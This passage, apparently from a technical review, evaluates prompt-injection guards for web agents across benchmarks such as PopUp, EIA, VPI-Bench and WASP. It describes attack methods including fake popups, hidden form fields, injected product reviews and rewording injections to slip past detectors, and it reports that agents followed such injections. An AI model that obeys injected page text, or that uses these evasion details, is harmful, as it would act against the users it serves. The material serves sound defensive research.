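The guard's reasoning trace gives no information about the label beyond what is in the input, but it could make the label easier to work out, as notes help with a long calculation. To test this, Na had the guard write several traces for each input. The majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. An estimate of the guard's leaning, taken from its internal state, was also about the same early in the trace as at the end.

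The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if reasoning corrected a wrong initial judgment every time, repeated traces would all end in the same verdict and the test would record no change. *Reasoning's Razor* also includes a clear case of reasoning changing the verdicts of Llama-3-8B before any fine-tuning. With reasoning off, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning on, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 that it had previously passed.

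Na expects reasoning to help on harder problems, such as policies with several steps or combined rules. Moderation may be too easy to show a benefit, since one simple measurement from a trained verdict-only classifier already separates harmful from harmless texts quite well. A review that contradicts the user's budget could be a harder case.

A guard might also benefit from reasoning without writing it out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which replaces the written trace with internal numerical representations. It had a higher F1 than the written-reasoning model it was trained from in two of three tests on familiar data and four of six on unfamiliar data. These tests again measured moderation rather than prompt injection detection, but they suggest that a guard may keep any benefit of training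 on traces without writing them in use.

### Comparing the page with the user's task

The best argument for a reasoning guard on the web is that it can compare the page with the user's request. In the kettle example, the guard has to combine three facts: a review instructs shopping assistants to buy something, the product costs £90, and the user's limit is £40. A trace lets the model write down each fact and use it in the next step, while a verdict-only model has to combine them before it produces its first token. *Reasoning's Razor* reports gains on multi-step questions, which makes it plausible that traces would help here.

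But the same comparison can lead a guard to approve an attack. In both failures that Chen and colleagues describe, WebAgentGuard's reasoning mentioned the injected instruction, but the model still classified the page as clean. In one, a page offered a price-finding script to a user who wanted affordable glasses. The guard's reasoning was that the page seemed to be guiding the user towards a utility script, that nothing overtly dangerous was visible, and that the script supported the user's request. Its final output was "negative".

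In the glasses case, the guard seems to have considered the injection and reasoned that it was acceptable, although Chen and colleagues say that the guard forgot about it. The guard checked whether the offer fitted the user's goal, but it also needed to check whether a stranger's page should be getting an agent to download a script. In the kettle case, an attacker could exploit this by promoting a £38 kettle instead of the £90 one. The kettle would then fit the user's budget, and a guard that checked only the budget in its reasoning would clear the review.

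Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, or whether a version of the model that outputs only a label would have caught the same attacks. Llama-3-8B's results suggest that the tendency is not unique to WebAgentGuard. With reasoning, Llama-3-8B raised hundreds fewer false alarms on the safety task, but its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it probably also missed many more unsafe texts. Chen and colleagues could test for this directly by measuring the probability WebAgentGuard gives to "positive" at several points in its reasoning on the attacks it missed. If that probability starts high and then falls, the reasoning is causing the misses.

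### Explanations for the person who decides

Written reasoning can also help people judge a warning, even if it doesn't make detection more accurate. When the gateway asks the user whether to continue, a bare warning gives the user little to go on. A note that a review contains instructions for shopping assistants to buy a different kettle would be much more useful. The reasoning would also help security staff who investigate alarms later.

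Na suggests using a guard that outputs only a verdict and generating an explanation only when someone needs one. In the earlier example of 100,000 pages and a 1% false positive rate, that would mean about 1,010 explanations instead of 100,000.

An explanation written after the verdict can't make that verdict more accurate, and a model that has to justify an alarm will probably produce a reason even when the alarm is false. A persuasive explanation of why a harmless cookie notice is an attack could make a user abandon a safe purchase. The guard should therefore quote the suspect text alongside any explanation so that the user can judge the text.

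## How do guards perform on websites they were not trained on?

Chen and colleagues tested WebAgentGuard on PopUp, EIA and VPI-Bench, three benchmarks from outside its own dataset. Cao and colleagues tested WARD on the same three and a fourth, WASP. WebAgentGuard caught roughly nine in ten attacks, and WARD caught every attack. How well these scores predict performance on an unfamiliar website depends on which parts of the test pages were new to the guard.

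### The four benchmarks

The table gives the page counts from WARD's tests.

| Benchmark | Injected pages | Clean pages | Where the attack is | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopUp | 2,682 | 2,682 | A popup, in the screenshot only | A click on the popup |
| EIA | 1,414 | 0 | An invisible form field, in the HTML only | The user's private data |
| VPI-Bench | 306 | 0 | A popup, chat message or email, visible on the screen | Private files, or actions the user never requested |
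| WASP | 84 | 0 | A GitLab issue or Reddit post, in both HTML and screenshot | Actions on the user's account, such as creating an access token |

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) drew fake popups on the screens of web and computer agents. The agents clicked on a popup in 86% of the steps where one appeared. By default, the popup's headline summarizes the user's request, so the popup looks like part of the task. Replacing the summary with a virus warning or a guess at the request reduced the attack's success rate by a relative 61% on average. Both guard teams rebuilt the attack on popular websites listed by Similarweb.

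In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) hid their attack in a transparent form field. They took 177 steps from Mind2Web in which an agent has to type personal data into a real site. They inserted a false field next to the real one, with text presenting it as the right place for the data and a script that sends the attacker whatever the agent types. VirusTotal, a conventional malware scanner, flagged none of these pages. Liao and colleagues tried eight positions for the false field, which makes 1,416 pages in total. WARD's test set has two fewer, so it probably contains one version of the attack in nearly every position.

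*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has fewer sites: rebuilt versions of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. On the first three, the attack is a popup over a screenshot of the real site, with 79 cases per site. Email has 46 cases and Messenger has 23. About 72% of the attacks need access to the user's computer, for example to find a file of bank details and copy it into a form.

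The full WASP suite has 168 tasks, 96 on GitLab and 72 on Reddit, according to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026). WARD's test set has 84 pages, half the number of tasks in WASP. *ceLLMate* (2025) explains that in the GitLab tasks, the user asks the agent to comment on or upvote an issue that contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) criticizes the default title of these issues as conspicuous and unrelated to the attack.

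WASP may therefore be an easy test for a guard. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that the attacker's goal is also explicit in PopUp and VPI-Bench.

### High recall without clean pages

EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP contain no clean pages, so high recall on them can be misleading. In tests by Cao and colleagues, PromptArmor caught 99.0% of the attacks in EIA and 98.8% of those in WASP. On PopUp, which does include clean pages, it had 87.9% recall and 49.9% precision. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 88% of the clean pages, so its alarms there did not help distinguish attacked pages from clean ones.

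VPI-Bench has a related weakness, because many of its pages share a template. In the same tests, Prompt Guard 1 caught 237 of the 306 attacks, which is the number of attacks on the three popup sites. Prompt Guard 2 caught 23, the number on Messenger, and GPT-5.4 missed 46, the number in the email client. The published results aren't broken down by platform, so these matches could be coincidences. They would also occur if a guard reacted to something that every page on a platform shares, perhaps the fixed text of the rebuilt site. Each platform would then pass or fail as a whole, and VPI-Bench would be closer to five tests than to 306. Running the guards on a copy of each page without the attack would show whether they were detecting the attack or the template.

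### WebAgentGuard away from its own pages

Chen and colleagues report the following recall for WebAgentGuard, the models it started from and GPT-4.1.

| Detector | Own evaluation pages | PopUp | EIA | VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 98.40% | 90.18% | 93.71% | 87.58% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 96.80% | 70.55% | 95.69% | 85.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 6.40% | 22.62% | 44.88% | 42.16% |
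| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 17.20% | 44.01% | 78.45% | 40.52% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 49.80% | 80.08% | 97.39% | 69.61% |

The larger WebAgentGuard had an accuracy of 99.20% on its developers' own pages, and its recall was 5 to 11 points lower on the outside benchmarks, a modest drop for a guard whose training pages all came from GPT-5. EIA's attacks don't appear in the screenshot, so the guard had to detect them using only one of the two sources it had learned to use. Training on 5,375 synthetic pages raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's recall on PopUp from 23% to 90%.

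GPT-4.1, by contrast, caught only half of the injections on the WebAgentGuard pages but 70% to 97% of those in the outside benchmarks. The outside attacks seem easier for a general model to recognize, probably because they ask for something plainly harmful, whereas most of the injections on the WebAgentGuard pages are harmless requests in the wrong place. WebAgentGuard's lower scores on the outside benchmarks are therefore probably due more to unfamiliar material than to difficult attacks.

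False alarms rose as well. The larger guard raised none in its own evaluation, but its 91.31% precision and 91.13% accuracy on PopUp imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean pages there. It might also flag clean versions of the EIA and VPI-Bench pages, but those benchmarks don't measure false alarms.

### WARD and general-purpose models

Cao and colleagues compared WARD with commercial models that they prompted to act as detectors but did not specially train. The table gives recall for these models and for the base model of the smaller WARD version before it was trained as a guard.

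| Detector | PopUp | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, 0.8B and 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.70% | 100% | 95.42% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.78% | 99.93% | 93.14% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.48% | 95.33% | 87.91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.59% | 100% | 84.97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.68% | 97.45% | 94.12% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.5-0.8B, before training | 74.31% | 78.71% | 67.65% | 85.71% |

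WARD achieved these scores while rarely flagging clean pages. On PopUp's 2,682 clean pages, the smaller version raised one false alarm and the larger version raised five, compared with about 48 for GPT-5.4 and about 10 for Sonnet 4.6. Before training, the small Qwen model flagged about 22% of the clean pages and missed a quarter of the attacks, so WARD's training reduced both kinds of error.

WARD's lead over the best general models is narrow outside VPI-Bench. All five commercial models in the table caught every attack in WASP, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also caught every attack in EIA. On PopUp, GPT-5.4 missed 11 of 2,682 attacks. On VPI-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 missed 14 of 306 attacks and GPT-5.4 missed 46.

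VPI-Bench is also the least independent of the four, because five of its ten authors later worked on WARD and four worked on WebAgentGuard. Nothing suggests that VPI-Bench pages entered either training set.

A small model that equals Sonnet 4.6 on these tests is still useful because it can run at every step the agent takes with much less computing power. Training mattered more than size here. Without guard training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model from the same family, caught 75.6% of the attacks in PopUp and 83.3% in VPI-Bench.

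Perfect scores on small test sets also don't rule out missed attacks. By the usual rule of thumb, a guard that catches all 84 attacks in WASP could still miss up to about 3.5% of similar attacks, even if the 84 pages were independent.

### When two papers test the same guard

Cao and colleagues also ran WebAgentGuard and several older guards on these benchmarks. The two papers share most of their authors, but their results often differ. Each cell lists the figure from Chen and colleagues first, then the one from Cao and colleagues.

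| Guard | Recall on PopUp | Recall on EIA | Recall on VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 90.18% / 76.14% | 93.71% / 84.72% | 87.58% / 78.10% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 70.55% / 37.55% | 95.69% / 95.47% | 85.95% / 89.54% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 33.12% / 1.79% | 10.81% / 12.45% | 64.38% / 77.45% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 2.06% / 0.30% | 92.79% / 0.85% | 0.00% / 7.52% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 4.02% / 0.00% | 21.77% / 0.00% | 68.95% / 0.00% |
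| GuardReasoner-VL | 1.34% / 0.00% | 58.87% / 0.00% | 4.90% / 0.00% |

The later figures are usually lower, but WebAgentGuard-4B gained almost four points on VPI-Bench and hardly changed on EIA. Also on EIA, Prompt Guard 1 scored about the same in both papers, while Prompt Guard 2 went from catching nearly everything to catching 12 pages. Making every guard a little stricter would not produce this pattern, so there may be several causes.

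A difference in the number of test pages cannot explain the result for Prompt Guard 2. All 13 recall figures that Chen and colleagues give for EIA correspond to whole numbers of pages out of 1,415, and WARD's test has 1,414. The two sets could still contain different versions of the attack. Liao and colleagues put the attacker's text either in the visible part of the HTML or in aria-label, an attribute that describes an element to screen readers. Chen and colleagues strip tag attributes from their pages, and Cao and colleagues keep only the text and the tag names. Either process would delete an attack in an attribute, leaving the guard a page with no malicious text.

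Prompt Guard 1's results on PopUp are a clearer sign that the teams ran the older guards differently. This guard reads only text, and the text in WARD's version of PopUp doesn't include the popup. In that version, it flagged 1.79% of the injected pages and the same share of the clean ones. In the test by Chen and colleagues, it flagged about 33% of each group, roughly 18 times the rate. Ordinary page text evidently triggered the flags in both tests, so the teams must have given the guard different text or used different rules for turning its scores into a verdict.

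One team may have scanned every segment of a page while the other scanned only the first, or one may have counted both of Prompt Guard 1's attack labels while the other counted only one. The prompt also matters for Llama Guard 3 Vision and GuardReasoner-VL, because a model designed to detect dangerous requests may need a prompt specifying that misplaced instructions count too.

WebAgentGuard's own scores may have changed for other reasons. Chen and colleagues used default generation settings, which can include some randomness, while Cao and colleagues turned random sampling off for the guards. The PopUp pages also differed. The figures from Chen and colleagues imply that about 48% of their pages were injected, compared with exactly half in WARD's set. In the later test, WebAgentGuard-8B caught fewer attacks but also flagged fewer clean pages, about 3% compared with 8% before. Part of the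 gap on PopUp could therefore come from the guard flagging pages less readily, with no change in how well it tells injected pages from clean ones.

The published details are not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most. WARD beats WebAgentGuard-8B in both sets of figures, but its lead on VPI-Bench is 12 points in one and 22 in the other. The older guards' scores are hard to interpret without the exact input and decision rule.

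### Guards beside live agents

Detection scores count each page separately. Both teams also ran their guards alongside working agents on VPI-Bench and measured how often the attacker succeeded. One agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to control a whole computer, and the other used a Gemini model and the open-source Browser Use framework to control a browser. The table gives the attack success rates reported by Cao and colleagues, averaged across the five platforms.

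| Defence | Computer agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.70% | 76.98% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 33.02% | 74.98% |
| GPT-4o as guard | 13.64% | 23.94% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 5.34% | 3.32% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 3.78% | 2.68% |
| WARD, 0.8B and 2B | 0% | 0% |

WebAgentGuard did better here than its recall would suggest. In the same paper, the larger version missed 22% of the VPI-Bench attacks. If those misses were independent of the browser agent's own mistakes, about 17% of the attacks would have succeeded, but only 3.3% did. This is probably because a live run gives the guard several chances to detect the same attack, and one alarm is enough to stop it.

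WebAgentGuard's remaining failures were mostly in messages and emails. Chen and colleagues reported live results for only Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, where at most 1.8% of attacks got past the guard. Cao and colleagues later added two more platforms and found that between about 5% and 13% of attacks succeeded. Training on GPT-5-generated web pages with random instructions inserted may not prepare a guard well for emails whose sender seems entitled to make requests.

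WARD's 0% in the live test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the test uses the same benchmark as the detection test, where WARD had already flagged all 306 attacks. When WARD flags a page, the agent's run stops there, so the agent can't complete the attack unless the user overrides the alarm. The live test does show that the guard works when an agent supplies the screenshots and text. It doesn't measure false alarms, which Cao and colleagues tested separately on the ordinary tasks in WebArena.

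The undefended rates in both guard papers match those in the original VPI-Bench paper to the decimal, but VPI-Bench lists the browser agent's model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the guard papers list Gemini 2.0 Pro. The guard teams may have reused the older results, and one of the model names may be wrong. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between guards, but the reported improvement over no defence may compare results from different models or separate sets of runs.

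### What was new to each guard

An unfamiliar site can differ from the training data in its pages, the location of the attack, the user's task and the agent that visits it. The tests cover some of these differences better than others.

| | New to WebAgentGuard | New to WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | All of them | Those in PopUp and WASP; uncertain for EIA and VPI-Bench |
| Place of the attack | Attacks in only the HTML or only the screenshot | Form fields |
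| User's task | Different wording and sites, but few kinds of task | Different wording and sites, but few kinds of task |
| Agent | Both live agents | The computer agent |

Transfer to new websites is tested most thoroughly, particularly for WebAgentGuard, which was not trained on any real websites. Cao and colleagues describe the sites in PopUp and WASP as unseen during WARD's training, but they don't say this about EIA or VPI-Bench in their summary of the benchmarks. WARD's real training pages came from popular websites, which could well include Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. WARD would not have trained on VPI-Bench's attacks, but it might have trained on pages from the same sites.

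WARD's training data included attacks in popups, messages, emails and posts, which covered every place tested except EIA's form fields. Cao and colleagues argue that a popup in PopUp looks quite different from one in WARD's training data, with another layout, position and wording. This is a fair point, and it makes WARD's result good evidence of transfer between popup designs, but weaker evidence of transfer to places absent from the training data. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on overlays alone, with no posts, it missed 12 of the 84 attacks in WASP.

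BrowseSafe can fail badly on attacks unlike those it was trained on. In tests by Cao and colleagues, it caught 94.8% of the attacks in EIA, which hide in HTML and try to steal personal data, much like those in its training set. It caught 66.7% of the attacks in WASP and none in PopUp or VPI-Bench. It could not have detected the PopUp attacks because it reads only HTML, and the popups appear only in screenshots.

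One of the two live tests also used a familiar agent framework, Browser Use, which Cao and colleagues had used to collect WARD's real training pages. Although a guard never sees the agent, the agent determines which pages the guard receives and how much of each page is in the screenshot. The test with the computer agent is therefore the better test of whether WARD works with an unfamiliar agent.

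User tasks are the least tested of the four. On VPI-Bench, a typical user asks for the cheapest glasses on Amazon or a summary of the day's news. Cao, Lim and colleagues found that a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent attempted 96.67% of the attacks in the email client when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.67% when asked for a summary. They suggest that an attack is more convincing when it resembles the work the agent is already doing. Such an attack might also be more likely to fool a guard that compares the page with the user's request, but the published recall figures don't separate the two kinds of task.

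The kettle review example combines several of these gaps. None of the four benchmarks puts attacks in product reviews, and the injected request closely resembles the user's own. A guard's perfect score on Amazon popups is weak evidence that it would notice one injected sentence among dozens of honest opinions on kettles.

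## Do guards recognise new attack styles, languages and page formats?

An attack can be new to a guard even on a familiar website. The attacker may use different wording or another language, or the guard may receive the page in an unfamiliar format. Many published tests can't measure how well guards handle these changes, because their training and test examples come from the same collections.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

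Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used leave-one-dataset-out testing to measure how much such tests exaggerate a detector's ability. Suppose a developer has three datasets: ordinary office emails, emails with injected instructions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless chatbot requests. In ordinary cross-validation, the developer pools all the texts, trains a classifier on four-fifths of them, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this with a different fifth each time until every text has been tested. Each round of training therefore includes texts from all three datasets.

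In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains on two datasets and tests on the third. If the third contains all the injected emails, every email in the training data is harmless, so the classifier may learn to pass anything formatted as an email. It would then miss the attacks in the third dataset. Standard cross-validation would not reveal this weakness, because the training data would always include some injected emails.

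Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. They cover jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract passwords, and injections in emails and tool outputs, along with ordinary emails and questions. The classifiers were simple probes that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. The table gives their AUROC, or how often they rank an attack above a harmless text.

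| Model supplying the activations | Cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap between cross-validation results and results on new datasets is 8 to 17 points. Cross-validation suggests that the Llama probe ranks a harmless text above an attack in 0.4% of pairs, but on a new dataset it does so in 8.8%.

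False alarms and missed attacks both increased when the test dataset was left out of training. The Llama probe wrongly flagged under 1% of Enron business emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. Its accuracy on BIPIA, a collection of mostly indirect injections, was 63.1% when that dataset was left out. Results on the same dataset also varied greatly between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, which hides them in tool responses, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

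A better threshold would not easily solve this, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The Llama probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 3%, but only 20.5% at a rate of 0.4%. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% at the 0.4% rate.

### What the probes had learned

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so any feature that identifies one of these eleven datasets also reveals the label. The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a text came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

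To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text. Let $w_j$ be the weight that the full classifier gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is its worst result across the datasets:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

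If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.4 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.2, so most of its apparent usefulness came from those emails. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The Llama count would fall to 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and rise to 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

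Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts barely separated attacks from harmless texts. Fomin gives email formatting and code patterns as examples of features that mainly identify a dataset. The other six were more active on attacks overall, but they still depended on particular datasets. One kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single mixed collection of prompts.

These shortcuts may not cause the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing all 14 changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close the gap. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

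The gap may be a different size for a guard fine-tuned on whole web pages, which is quite different from probes trained on short prompts. But if the attacks and clean pages used to train a web guard come from different sources, it too could learn to recognise the source instead of the attack. By Fomin's standard, WebAgentGuard's and WARD's results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence of transfer than their scores on their developers' own pages.

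### Attacks with no explicit instruction

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. Its malicious examples are 991 text segments and 2,022 images, taken from six published attacks. Two people checked each text segment for an explicit instruction, and 390 had none. In the default setup, none of the detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents.

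Of the 390 segments, 186 come from EIA's false form fields and 204 from VWA-Adv. In VWA-Adv, the attacker changes a product photo too slightly for a person to notice, but the model that writes captions for the agent then produces text that suits the attacker. The table gives recall for three text detectors and for a combination that flags a segment if any of five detectors does.

| Attack | Segments | PromptArmor | Prompt Guard 2 | DataSentinel | Any of five |
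|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With an explicit instruction* | | | | | |
| EIA form fields | 62 | 91.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench web text | 114 | 95.6% | 0% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| VPI-Bench emails and messages | 31 | 54.8% | 0% | 38.7% | 71.0% |
| WASP posts and issues | 84 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% | 60.7% |
| VWA-Adv captions | 94 | 40.4% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| Popups | 216 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.4% |
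| *Without one* | | | | | |
| VWA-Adv captions | 204 | 0% | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |
| EIA form fields | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Between them, the five detectors caught 17 of the 390 segments without an explicit instruction. Excluding popups, they caught 285 of the 385 segments with one. Popups also contain instructions, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text obscures them.

Part of this failure comes from how the detectors define an attack. PromptArmor prompts a model to say whether the text contains a malicious instruction, so "no" is a defensible answer when the text contains no instruction. DataSentinel checks whether a text can make a model abandon its instructions, so it may not detect a misleading label on a form field. A detector that looked more broadly for deception might do better, but it would need a different question or different training data.

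Liu and colleagues also rewrote the WASP attacks by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping their intent. PromptArmor's recall fell from 70.2% to 35.7%, or from 59 of the 84 segments to 30. The main results give a starting recall of 60.7% rather than 70.2%, which suggests some variation between runs, but the drop is much larger than that difference. An attacker could make the same change without access to the detector.

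The image results show a similar divide between visible and invisible attacks. GPT-4o, prompted to inspect screenshots, flagged 75% of those with popups, far more than the text detectors did. It also flagged 93% of WASP screenshots and 94% of those from VPI-Bench, with a false positive rate of 0.3% on clean screenshots. But it caught none of the 283 VWA-Adv screenshots and none of the 500 from WebInject, an attack that changes a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

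A combination of five image detectors flagged about 12% of the VWA-Adv screenshots and 13% of the WebInject screenshots. However, it also flagged 17% of clean screenshots, so these results are no evidence that it detected either attack. An attacker tunes WebInject's pixel changes to the agent's model, so a guard built on a different model won't necessarily react to them. This tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which makes WebInject less of a threat to agents that run on private commercial models.

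Adding web attacks to a simple text classifier's training data helped it detect only attacks of the same kind. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the WASP attacks, and its recall on the other half rose from zero to 90%, but it still caught none of the attacks from outside WASP. Some image classifiers transferred better but raised more false alarms, and one flagged 20% of clean screenshots.

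The detectors in WAInjectBench are mostly small or old, and they judged segments without the rest of the page. Newer models that are given full pages may do better. In tests by Cao and colleagues, WARD and GPT-5.4 caught every EIA attack, although the published results don't separate attacks with explicit instructions from those without.

### Injections collected from production websites

Researchers wrote nearly all the attacks described so far. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues instead collected most of their injections from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the resulting 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 are built around an injection from a production website, and the rest reuse injections from the original BrowseSafe.

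They started with about 1.15 million pages that the agent's existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each vote twice on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. They kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four yes votes out of six. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote the text around each injection to protect privacy, leaving the injection unchanged. Further checks removed more pages.

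This makes the attacks more realistic, but it also favours attacks that existing detectors can recognise. The dataset excludes injections that both the classifier and the patterns missed, as well as those that fooled most of the voting models. About 96% of the attacks are labelled "explicit" and 1% "stealth". A high score on BrowseSafe++ is therefore weak evidence that a guard can detect the attacks without explicit instructions that defeated the detectors in WAInjectBench.

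### Two detectors trained on pairs

Each attacked page has a clean copy with the same task and surrounding content. Chen and colleagues used these pairs to train two guards, one that reads text and one that reads screenshots, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. Both start from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and output only a score.

Let $f(x^+)$ be the guard's score for the attacked page and $f(x^-)$ its score for the clean copy. Training minimizes this loss:

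$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{BCE}(f(x^+), 1) + \text{BCE}(f(x^-), 0)\big] + \lambda \ln\big(1 + e^{\,m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)}\big)$$

The first part is binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual penalty for putting a page in the wrong class. The second part penalizes the guard unless the attacked page scores well above its copy. Here $m$ is the desired margin, set to 0.5, and $\lambda$ controls how much the second part counts. If the attacked page scores 2 and its copy scores 1, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 0.47, and it drops to 0.03 if the copy scores −2 instead. Harmless instructions on the page appear in both versions, so the guard can't use them to separate the two.

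The text guard trains on pairs of short passages, one from around the injection and one from the same place in the clean copy. When it checks a page, it scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the whole page. A single injected sentence can therefore trigger an alarm wherever it appears, but one misjudged window can also cause a false alarm on a long clean page.

### The same page in four formats

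Agents receive pages in different formats, so Chen and colleagues provide each page as HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), an accessibility tree (a structured outline made for tools such as screen readers) and a screenshot. They checked that the injection survived in all four. The table gives F1 and the false positive rate for the text formats on 9,175 test pairs.

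| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 / 20.99% | 88.96 / 21.21% | 89.67 / 19.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 / 25.32% | 89.54 / 20.98% | 87.44 / 27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |

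BrowseSafe-Guard has the highest F1 in every format, but outside HTML its advantage comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks in Markdown, compared with 94% for BrowseSafe-Guard, and about 96% in accessibility trees, compared with 92%. With a stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard had a false positive rate of about 1% in all three formats, and its implied recall was 97% in HTML but only about 83% in the other two.

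On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 of 93.32 and a false positive rate of 6.08%. The best of the four prompted models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 78.70 and a false positive rate of 28.08%. None of the frontier models in the table were tested on screenshots, so this comparison only shows BrowseSafe-Guard leading cheaper models.

The comparison also favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the other models only received a prompt. The wording of a prompt can change results a great deal. When Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. Prompt wording may also explain Sonnet 5's false alarms. The model appears to have judged the clean copies harmless when Chen and colleagues built the dataset, but it flagged at least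 a fifth of them in the test, which used a different prompt.

BrowseSafe-Guard may also have learned artefacts of how the dataset was made. Haiku's instructions were to rewrite every passage of eight words or more, so Haiku often wrote every long passage on a page except the injection. A guard could learn to detect the change of author, or traces that the insertion left in the HTML. Conversion to Markdown would remove those traces, which would help to explain why BrowseSafe-Guard does five points better on HTML while Astra does about equally well in every format. Astra's high recall without training shows that the meaning of the injections is also a strong clue. Running BrowseSafe-Guard on production pages that nobody had rewritten would show how much it relies on each of these clues.

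The format also affected which attacks the models caught. In Markdown, recall dropped by about 14 to 16 points for attacks that override the agent's preferences, assign it a new role or tempt it with supposed tools, but by only 4 points for direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. Of these, the kettle review probably most resembles an attack on the agent's preferences.

Checking a page in several formats can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted. The false positive rate for the combined check is not reported, but it would also rise because each format adds another chance of a false alarm.

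Chen and colleagues also tested the same models as agents. This gives better evidence about the value of a separate check than the VPI-Bench comparison, which used different models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged that injection when its only job was to look for one. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

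### Other languages and later attacks

BrowseSafe++ contains pages and injections in dozens of languages, but Chen and colleagues do not report detection scores for each language. The overall scores mostly reflect English, which appears in 8,350 of the 9,175 test injections. Spanish appears in 314, Russian in 123, Japanese in 17 and Hindi in 4. A guard that missed every injection containing Japanese would lose only 0.2 percentage points of recall.

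In 24.4% of all pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because an English injection sits on a page in another language. These attacks may be relatively easy to detect, since the change of language is a clue. An injection in fluent Japanese on a Japanese page is a better test of whether a guard can recognise attacks in Japanese.

Fomin's results offer a little direct evidence about new languages. When Fomin left a collection of 1,034 multilingual jailbreaks out of the training data, the Llama probe caught 55.8% of them. The collection was also new to the probe in other ways, so language may not be the main reason for the misses.

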